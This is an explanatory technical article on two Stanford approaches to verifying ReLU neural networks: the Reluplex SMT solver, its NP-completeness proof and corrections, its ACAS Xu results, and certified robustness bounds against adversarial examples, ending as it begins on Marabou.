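# Reluplex and semidefinite certificates: two Stanford approaches to verifying neural networks

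## The question both groups set out to answer

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A network's behaviour depends on many numbers set by training on data, so nobody can work out what it will do by reading a list of rules, as is sometimes possible with an ordinary program. In 2017 and 2018, two groups at Stanford took up this problem, one from formal verification (the field that proves hardware and software correct) and one from machine learning.

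The formal verification group was Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer. *Reluplex*, which they put online in February 2017 and presented that July at the conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), described a solver that searches for an input on which the network misbehaves or proves that none exists. The machine learning group was Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018, they computed a limit on the damage an attacker can do and trained a network to make that limit small. Later that year, at the NeurIPS conference, they presented *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, which gave a tighter limit that also works on networks other people have trained.

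Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered imperceptibly so that a classifier makes a mistake. Defences that withstood every known attack kept failing against new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues counted seven defences published at ICLR 2018 alone that one set of attacks broke. These failures made proof attractive, because a proof that covers every permitted alteration also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

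### Networks, properties and proof

The networks in these papers pass numbers forward through layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when this sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer produces the outputs. In a classifier, these are one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

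The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, the network would be one linear function, and checking it would reduce to linear programming, which has fast standard algorithms, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes. With ReLUs, the function is piecewise linear and may have very many pieces.

A property is a statement about the network's outputs for every input in a stated region. Katz and his co-authors worked with networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. One of their properties is that the network never issues the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead within a certain range. Raghunathan's group worked with images of handwritten digits. Their region is the set of images in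 which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of a given image by at most a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε (epsilon). The property is that the classifier labels every image in the region correctly. Their usual radius was 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Testing cannot establish either kind of property, because the region contains infinitely many inputs and a tester can try only finitely many. The network may not behave smoothly between the tested points. For a single input x, the sum ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d) is zero except on a stretch of width 2d beginning at a, where it rises to a peak and falls back. Multiplying the sum by a large weight can make the peak as high as one likes. Three ReLUs are therefore enough to hide a violation between any two tests, however close together. Engineers had run an earlier version of the collision avoidance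 system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this sort of testing insufficient for a network because it cannot rule out violations between the tested points.

Testing can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails, but no number of passing tests can prove the property. Solvers like Reluplex search for a counterexample directly. The user encodes the network together with the *negation* of the property. If some input meets all the constraints, the solver returns SAT ("satisfiable"), and that input is a counterexample. If no input does, it returns UNSAT and the property holds.

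A verification method is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A method that always returned "don't know" would be sound but useless, so the usefulness of a sound method depends on how often it reaches a verdict and how long it takes.

For classifiers, the question can be stated as a maximisation. For a given image and wrong class, the worst-case margin is the largest value, over all permitted perturbations of the image, of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If it is negative for every wrong class, no permitted perturbation changes the answer. Finding this maximum exactly is hard, but it can be bounded from both sides. Any attack gives a lower bound, since the worst perturbation is at least as bad as the one the attack found. Projected gradient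 descent (PGD) is a strong attack that changes the image in small steps that each increase the network's error, and pulls it back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the problem with an easier one that allows more solutions than the real one, so its maximum is at least as large. If the upper bound is negative for every wrong class, it is a certificate, a proof that the classifier is safe on this image.

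Over a test set, the PGD error is a lower bound on the error under the worst possible attack, and the certified error is an upper bound. On one four-layer digit classifier, at radius 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues found that PGD produced errors on 9% of 1,000 test images, while they could not certify 18%. For about one image in eleven, the attack found no error and the proof could not rule one out.

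The direction of the bound also matters during training. Adversarial training, the usual defence, lowers the network's error against a particular attack, and that error is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out in their first paper that the network looks better than it is where this bound is loose, so training drifts towards networks on which the attack performs badly, whether or not a better attack would succeed. Training on an upper bound tends to avoid places where the bound is loose, because the network looks worse than it is there.

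### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. Raghunathan and colleagues used it to compare relaxations, and it is the example for every method here.

- The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1.
- The hidden units are z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).
- The output is z1 + z2.

To find the largest possible output, we can split the problem into four cases, since each of the two ReLUs is either active or inactive. Within each case, the output is a linear function of the inputs, because an active ReLU equals its input and an inactive one equals 0. The two diagonals of the square of inputs divide it into four triangles, one for each case.

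| z1 | z2 | Where this happens | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2, anywhere on the edge x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

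(Both formulas give the same value on the border between two cases, so the border can belong to either.) The true maximum is 2, so the property "the output never exceeds 1.5" is false, with (1, 0) as a counterexample, and "the output never exceeds 3" is true.

Methods that take less computation can give looser bounds on the maximum output. Trying only the input (0.5, 0.25) gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, a correct lower bound that is too low. Bounding the two units separately gives an upper bound of 4, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each at most 2. This bound is correct but too high, because z1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and z2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1. Bounding units separately is sound, because the bounds it proves always hold, but it is not complete, because it cannot prove the true statement that the output never exceeds 3. The relaxations in later sections differ largely in how much of the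 connection between z1 and z2 they keep.

The case-by-case method works for any ReLU network. It fixes which units are active, solves the resulting linear program, and repeats this for every combination. But each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so n ReLUs give 2^n. Some combinations may be impossible, but in some networks all 2^n occur. For example, if the hidden units are ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2), ..., ReLU(xn), every pattern of signs among the inputs produces a different case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300, or roughly 2 × 10^90, combinations.

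Having few inputs helps if the network is shallow. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU divides the input plane along one straight line. Since n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, 300 ReLUs produce at most 45,151, which a computer can handle easily. This advantage disappears with more layers, because the output of a single unit in a later layer can bend along many lines.

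### NP-completeness, and a proof that needed repair

Almost certainly, no algorithm escapes the explosion in every case. In an appendix, Katz and colleagues claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof whose length and checking time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

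Proving a problem NP-complete requires showing that it is in NP and that it is at least as hard as a problem already known to be NP-complete. Katz and his co-authors used 3-SAT as the known problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or", such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

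Their construction turns a formula into a network with one input per variable, 0 for false and 1 for true. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three entries are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0; otherwise, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The last unit adds the y values, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal n, the number of clauses in the formula. An input of zeros and ones meets this constraint exactly when it satisfies the formula, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

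The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and linear constraints can confine them to the interval from 0 to 1 but cannot exclude the values in between. Katz and his co-authors therefore added another small piece of network to each input, computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a tiny constant unrelated to perturbations, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1.

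Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that this check does not work, because x = 2ε gives an output of 0, which is within the permitted range, and every x between 0 and 1 also passes. Setting all inputs to 1/2 shows the problem. Every entry in every clause is then 1/2, negated or not, so each clause sums to 3/2, every y equals 1, and the output is n. The network would therefore accept any formula, including an unsatisfiable one.

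Sälzer and Lange made a small repair. They replaced the faulty piece with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 and required it to equal zero, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and his co-authors had meanwhile fixed the same fault differently in an extended version of their paper. They kept their expression but required its output to lie between ε/2 and ε, which rules out the middle of the interval, where the expression is 0.

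The other half of the proof also had a gap, which the extended version did not close. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and his co-authors used a satisfying input as the short proof, which can be checked by running it through the network and testing the constraints. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no reason why some satisfying input should have a short description. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the journal version of their paper, supplied one. It uses a different short proof, a list stating whether each ReLU is active. Once that list is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, as in the table above, which can be solved in polynomial time. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial size, so a short satisfying input does exist. The argument also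 shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because a network with a bounded number of them can be checked in polynomial time no matter how many inputs it has.

So the theorem still holds. Sälzer and Lange wrote from the start that the proofs contained flaws but that there was no reason to doubt the result. Reluplex still gets most of the credit. For example, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) attributes the result to Reluplex without mentioning the correction. The corrected version is also stronger than the original. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. The problem is also hard for narrow networks.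 According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one input between 0 and 1, and at most four units per layer, ever outputs 0.

Two further facts bear on what each Stanford group could hope to achieve. First, the theorem is about finding an input that violates a property. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the opposite question, whether a property holds for every input, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, but researchers generally don't expect every true property to have a short proof. Second, approximating a network's minimum output is also hard. The network built in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* outputs 0 for some input if the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every input otherwise. A fast method that always found the minimum to within less than 1/4 would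 therefore solve 3-SAT. So unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, every fast bounding method is off by at least 1/4 on some networks.

This doesn't mean that the networks people build are hard to verify, and both groups were betting that many are not. Katz and his co-authors kept their method complete, accepting that their solver might take impractically long on some networks. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang chose a polynomial-time computation and accepted that their bound might be too loose to prove some true properties.

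## Reluplex: an exact answer by search

Formal verification checks a finished artefact, such as a chip or a program, and the only acceptable results are a proof that it meets its specification or an example of it failing. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) recommends using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula, for example one over real numbers, can be satisfied.

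For a neural network, the artefact to verify is the list of trained weights. Katz (2018) began the lecture *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* by noting that software is everywhere, increasingly complex and very difficult to write by hand. Training avoids writing the program by hand, but it produces one that nobody designed line by line. A proof about the weights holds however they were produced, so the verifier needs no theory of why training works. A counterexample is also useful, because engineers can run the network on it, see the failure and retrain.

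Katz and colleagues wanted this answer without simplifying the network or the region, and they criticised two earlier methods for making such simplifications. Bastani and colleagues (2016) considered only a neighbourhood small enough that every ReLU stays in one state, which leaves it unclear how to handle an input where some ReLU is on the border between active and inactive. Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced the neighbourhood with a finite set of points, so their proofs assume that nothing goes wrong between the points. Methods that used a general-purpose SMT solver avoided this assumption, but they had to refine an approximation repeatedly and had handled networks of at most 20 hidden units.

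### Simplex, for the linear part

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, and simplex is the standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. People mostly use simplex to find the best solution, but Reluplex needs only the first phase, which finds any solution or shows that there is none.

Simplex begins by turning every inequality into a bound on a single variable. For u + v ≥ 3, it introduces a new variable s, adds the equation s = u + v, and gives s a lower bound of 3. The problem then consists of equations, plus a lower and an upper bound on each variable, where either bound may be infinite. The equations together are called the tableau. Each equation has one variable, called a basic variable, alone on the left and a weighted sum of non-basic variables on the right.

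The algorithm also keeps a current value for every variable. All values start at 0, so the equations hold from the outset, though some values may be out of bounds. Simplex moves the values into their bounds while keeping the equations true, with two operations:

- An *update* changes the value of one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
- A *pivot* swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. It solves the basic variable's equation for the other variable and substitutes the result into the remaining equations. This rewrites the tableau without changing any value or any solution.

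If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, one update fixes it. Simplex can't update a basic variable directly, because its equation determines its value. Instead, it searches that equation for a non-basic variable with slack, meaning one that can move in the needed direction without leaving its own bounds. It pivots the two and then updates the out-of-bounds variable. This can push other variables out of bounds, which the algorithm handles in later rounds.

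When all values are within bounds, the answer is SAT. When a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation has slack, the answer is UNSAT. In the example above, suppose u and v can each be at most 1. With both at 1, s is 2, which is short of 3, and no variable on the right-hand side can increase.

### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

A ReLU is not linear, but it can be described with an "or": either its input is at least 0 and the output equals the input, or its input is at most 0 and the output is 0. SMT solvers can work with such descriptions. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) explains that a lazy SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles the true-or-false structure of a formula, with theory solvers that each cover one subject, such as arithmetic. If the formula describes each ReLU with an "or", the SAT solver picks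 a state for every ReLU and passes the resulting linear problem to simplex. For n ReLUs it may do this 2^n times, and Katz and colleagues reported that this exponential growth occurs in practice as well as in theory.

Reluplex instead treats the ReLU as part of the arithmetic. It represents each hidden unit with two variables. The backward-facing variable b is the weighted sum the unit receives from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable f is the value it passes to the next. The tableau has equations for b and equations that use f, but none connecting the two. The solver keeps a separate list of pairs (b, f) for which f should equal max(0, b).

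Simplex tolerates values that are out of bounds for a while, and Reluplex also tolerates pairs that break the ReLU relation. Four rules deal with a broken pair:

- *Update_b* sets b to the current value of f, provided that f is not negative.
- *Update_f* sets f to max(0, b).
- *PivotForRelu* makes b or f non-basic by a pivot, because the two update rules work only on non-basic variables.
- *ReluSplit* is the case split. It applies when the bounds on b allow both signs, and it solves the rest of the problem twice, once with the unit active and once with it inactive.

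The solver reports SAT only when every value is within its bounds and no pair is broken.

These rules can be applied in many orders, and the order affects how fast the solver runs. Katz and colleagues had the solver fix all out-of-bounds values before repairing a broken pair, which could put other values out of bounds again. They counted the repairs and pivots for each ReLU and split on it only when the count reached 5, a threshold they chose by experiment. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the procedure as a depth-first search that tries a greedy fix before each split. The strategy assumes that most ReLUs can be repaired or don't affect the answer, so only a few need splitting. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to look for regions where a classifier is robust, likewise attributes Reluplex's speed to solving the linear constraints eagerly and leaving the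 ReLUs until they need attention.

### A query answered without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrated the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

They stated that this network's output always equals its input. But the weights and equations they printed give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|, so an input of −0.5 gives 0.5. To reproduce the input, the output unit would have to subtract the second ReLU instead of adding it. The slip does not affect the query or its solution, because |x| and x agree on the interval from 0 to 1. If the query allowed inputs from −1 to 0 instead, the printed network would give SAT and the intended one UNSAT.

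The equations are a1 = b1 − x, a2 = b2 + x and a3 = y − f1 − f2. The extra variables a1, a2 and a3 have lower and upper bounds of 0, which forces b1 = x, b2 = −x and y = f1 + f2. They are the basic variables at the start. The forward-facing variables f1 and f2 have a lower bound of 0, and b1 and b2 have no bounds.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
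| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is not 0 |
| Pivot a3 with f1, update a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f1 is not max(0, b1) |
| Update_b on b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 is not 0 |
| Pivot a1 with x, update a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is not 0 |
| Pivot a2 with b2, update a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

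The solver stops with SAT and x = 0.5. It never had to split into active and inactive cases for either ReLU, because the first repair of a pair also satisfied the second ReLU, with b2 at −0.5 and f2 still at 0.

This was partly luck. In the fifth row, b1 also had slack, so the solver could have pivoted a1 with b1 instead of x. The update would then have returned b1 to 0 and broken the first ReLU again. The same choice could come up after the next repair, so the search needs a limit on repairs to guarantee that it ends. The choice of pivot also has a large effect on how long the search takes.

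### Showing that no input exists

In the two-input network from the previous section, each input lies between −1 and 1, the ReLUs receive b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2, and the output is y = f1 + f2. The query is whether y can reach 2.2. The answer is UNSAT because the largest output is 2.

Simplex alone detects no contradiction, because setting f1 to 2.2 and every other hidden value to 0 satisfies all the equations and bounds. This assignment violates the first ReLU, and b1 can't be raised to 2.2 to fix it because x1 + x2 can't exceed 2. Suppose the solver instead sets x1 = x2 = 1 and f1 = 2. The output then needs another 0.2 from f2, but b2 is 0. Raising b2 to 0.2 means lowering x2 to 0.8, which reduces b1 to 1.8 and violates the first ReLU again. Such repairs shift the shortfall between the two units without removing it. After five repairs to one ReLU, the solver splits on it, and it splits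 on the other if either half remains open.

With both ReLUs active, f1 = b1 and f2 = b2, so the output equation becomes y = 2·x1. When x1 reaches its upper bound of 1, y is 2 and no variable in the equation can be adjusted to raise it further, so simplex fails. The output is also at most 2 in the other three cases, so they fail too and the answer is UNSAT.

Bound tightening reaches the same answer without a split. Since each input is between −1 and 1, b1 and b2 are at most 2, and so are f1 and f2. A pivot turns the output equation into f1 = y − f2. Because y is at least 2.2 and f2 is at most 2, f1 is at least 0.2. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so the solver can fix the first ReLU as active, and the same argument applies to the second. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, contradicting the lower bound of 2.2.

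For any equation in the tableau, setting each non-basic variable to whichever of its bounds makes the sum smallest gives a lower bound for the basic variable, and the opposite choice gives an upper bound. These bounds hold whatever the variables' current values are, and they can be used to tighten others. Linear programming software uses this operation sparingly because it takes time, but Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because the solver never has to split on a ReLU that the bounds have already fixed. Their solver tightened bounds for one variable after each pivot and went through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. Often, after it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed all the others.

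Tightening also exposes dead ends. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of guesses is impossible and the solver backtracks. Conflict analysis, a technique from SAT solving, lets it undo several splits at once. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Trying the alternatives in the sixth, seventh and eighth splits would not remove the contradiction, so the solver undoes all three and returns to the fifth.

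If the lower bound on a ReLU's input b is a tiny negative number, the solver can optionally raise it to 0 and treat the unit as active. Any counterexample it then finds is real. If it finds none, one may still exist in the part of the region that the solver cut off, so this shortcut is useful only for SAT answers.

### Why the answers are right, and one gap in the rules

The soundness argument for Reluplex has one part for SAT answers and one for UNSAT answers. For SAT, pivots and updates preserve the original equations and no rule loosens a bound, so values that pass the final check satisfy the original problem, including its ReLUs. For UNSAT, Katz and colleagues showed that the search never discards a solution. Pivots and updates do not change which solutions the bounds allow, and a tightened bound excludes only values that the equations already ruled out. A case split requires b to be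 at least 0 in one branch and at most 0 in the other, so every solution remains in at least one branch. Simplex cannot fail in a branch that contains a solution, so if every branch fails, the problem has no solution.

To prove that Reluplex is complete, it is enough to describe one strategy that always finishes, even a slow one. The case-by-case method from the previous section works if simplex solves each linear problem using a known pivot rule that prevents cycling. The faster strategy also finishes, because it repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before splitting on it, and there are finitely many ReLUs.

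The completeness argument needs a stronger split rule than the one in the 2017 paper. As printed there, ReluSplit sets the lower or the upper bound of b to 0 and leaves f unchanged. No equation ties f to b, so the bounds in a branch do not force the ReLU relation to hold. In the two-input network, the branch where both ReLUs are active still allows x1 = x2 = 0, b1 = b2 = 0 and f1 = f2 = 1.1. These values give an output of 2.2 and satisfy every equation and bound, so simplex finds no conflict. The paper's lemma that no solution gets lost covers any values that satisfy the linear constraints, including values that violate the ReLUs. The printed rules can therefore prove UNSAT only where the linear constraints already conflict by themselves.

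The extended version of the paper, which also corrected the hardness proof, closed this gap by making the split add the equation f = b in the active case and set f to 0 in the inactive case. The four cases above use this version of the rule. The solver behind the 2017 results presumably linked b and f in the same way, since almost none of its UNSAT answers would have been possible otherwise.

That solver also used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle lead it to a wrong answer even though the rules are sound.

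### The aircraft networks and the other solvers

ACAS Xu chose its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. To save memory, its developers trained one neural network to replace the table, then 45 smaller ones to make the lookup faster. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds). It takes the remaining five measurements as inputs: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong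 turn is 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the *lowest* score is the network's advice.

Before using Reluplex on real properties, Katz and colleagues compared it with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and the linear programming solver Gurobi. They picked two of the networks arbitrarily and posed eight simple queries, each to check whether one output could reach a given value. They gave every solver four hours per query.

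| Solver | Queries answered, of 8 | Time for each, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |

The result is lopsided, but the test was narrow. All eight queries had the answer SAT, so the comparison measures how fast each solver finds a satisfying input. It doesn't measure how fast each one proves that no such input exists, which is harder and is the reason for having a verifier. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs.

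Gurobi was the fastest on the three queries it answered. Its logs showed that it was quick when it did not need to split cases and ran out of time when it did. The encoding may have contributed to the timeouts. Each ReLU has a 0-or-1 variable for whether the unit is active, and its output must be at most M times this variable, where M is a very large constant. This forces the output to 0 when the variable is 0. However, Gurobi starts by letting these variables take fractional values. If M is a million, a value of 0.001 allows an output of 1,000, so the constraint barely restricts the ReLU until Gurobi splits on the variable. Setting M according to each unit's actual range would have made the constraint tighter.

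### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that the networks ought to have. The times are totals over all networks with that result.

| | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Time (s) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 394,517 (the 41) | 1,522,384 |
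| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 463 and 82,419 | 88,388 and 284,515 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 19,355 | 58,914 |
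| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | holds | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away (another network and a smaller region): clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 19,944 | 88,520 |

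Each case tested one property on one network, and there were 171 cases. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 solved cases took a little over ten days of computing, including about 110 hours for the 41 proofs of property 1. Later solvers have greatly reduced these times.

Reluplex avoided most of the search. Its 41 proofs of property 1 took about 37,000 splits each on average, compared with 2^300 possible combinations of ReLU states. For every property that Reluplex settled, the average depth of the nested splits was between 21 and 69, far below the total of 300 ReLUs, so it never had to guess the states of most ReLUs.

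Property 3 covers a narrow region, with the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead, and Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network. Property 7 covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the whole range of speeds, and the solver did not finish. Smaller regions generally help because their tighter input bounds let bound tightening fix more ReLUs before any split. But property 9 also covers a fairly small region, and it took nearly 28 hours.

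The form of the property also matters, because the rules work on a list of constraints that must all hold at once. A network violates property 3 if it gives clear of conflict the lowest score, which amounts to four inequalities that must all hold. It violates property 9 if any of the four other advisories scores at least as well as strong left, so to prove the property the solver has to rule out each of the four separately.

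The 35 violations of property 2 came from a mistake in the specification, not a fault in the networks. Katz and colleagues explained that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and they judged this acceptable. The property applied to exactly the networks whose previous advisory was *not* clear of conflict, where this bias makes violations more likely. An exact verifier checks only whether a network satisfies the stated property, so people still have to decide whether that property is the right one.

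For property 8, the solver found an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The study therefore gives good evidence that the solver can find a real violation in a network of this size, but weaker evidence that it finds violations that testing misses.

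Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice in a single situation, so none of them rules out a collision. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole encounter, as both aircraft move and the advice changes. Katz and colleagues pointed to separate work that had identified the regions in which an earlier, table-based controller is safe from collisions. They proposed combining the two methods to verify that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

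### Local and global robustness

The same solver can check the property that Raghunathan's group studied. Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input that differs from it by at most the perturbation radius in each coordinate. They tested five arbitrarily chosen inputs at five radii on one ACAS Xu network. The table gives the solver's answer and the time in seconds for each combination.

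| | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
| Point 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
| Point 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| Point 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| Point 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

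The solver settled all 25 questions, 19 of them with a proof. For points 1 and 4, the largest safe radius lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and repeatedly halving that interval would locate it to any desired precision. An incomplete method cannot do this, because a radius it fails to prove safe may still be safe.

Proofs take much longer as the radius grows. At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, raises the time from 6 seconds to about four hours, a factor of more than two thousand. (The radii presumably refer to rescaled inputs, since 0.1 feet and 0.1 radians would hardly be comparable disturbances.) The time to find a counterexample does not follow this pattern. At point 4, the solver took 2 seconds at the largest radius and 1,168 seconds at half that radius, because the search stops at the first solution it finds and its length depends heavily on the order in which it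 explores the possibilities.

Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods somebody chose to check. Katz and colleagues therefore also defined global robustness, which covers all inputs simultaneously. The query contains two copies of the network, with inputs that differ by at most the perturbation radius, and the property is that corresponding outputs differ by at most a fixed tolerance. Local robustness compares answers, but the global definition has to compare scores, because any network that gives two different answers over a connected region has a border between them, and inputs on either side of that border can be arbitrarily close together.

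Global robustness is much harder to prove. The query needs two copies of the network, which for ACAS Xu means 600 ReLUs, and it covers the whole range of inputs instead of a small neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues proved it only for small networks.

### Networks that are easier to verify

Size was the main obstacle. The solver took days on networks of 300 ReLUs, while Kuper and colleagues thought practical use would require handling thousands of units. One of the two remedies they proposed was to keep building solvers that handle ReLUs directly, since the gain in Reluplex came from doing this instead of turning each ReLU into an "or" for a general-purpose solver to work through.

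The other was to change the networks. Their early experiments suggested that many layers with a few units each are easier for the solver than a few layers with many units. They also expected pruned networks and networks with low-precision weights to be easier to verify, and these networks run faster and use less memory. The ACAS Xu developers had split one large network into 45 to suit the hardware, which had also made each property easier to check. These suggestions all concern the size and shape of a network, and Kuper and colleagues did not propose changing the training objective to make the weights easier to verify.

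## Marabou, rounding errors and proofs that others can check

The Reluplex group rewrote its solver from scratch to handle larger networks and presented the result, Marabou, at CAV in 2019. Marabou keeps Reluplex's search strategy but changes other parts of the solver.

### What Marabou changed

Marabou has its own simplex solver. Reluplex had passed the linear part of each problem to GLPK, a free linear programming package, and translating queries and reading back the results slowed Reluplex down. Such packages also usually leave variables at one of their bounds, while a ReLU may need a value in between. They don't expose internal state that could help tighten bounds.

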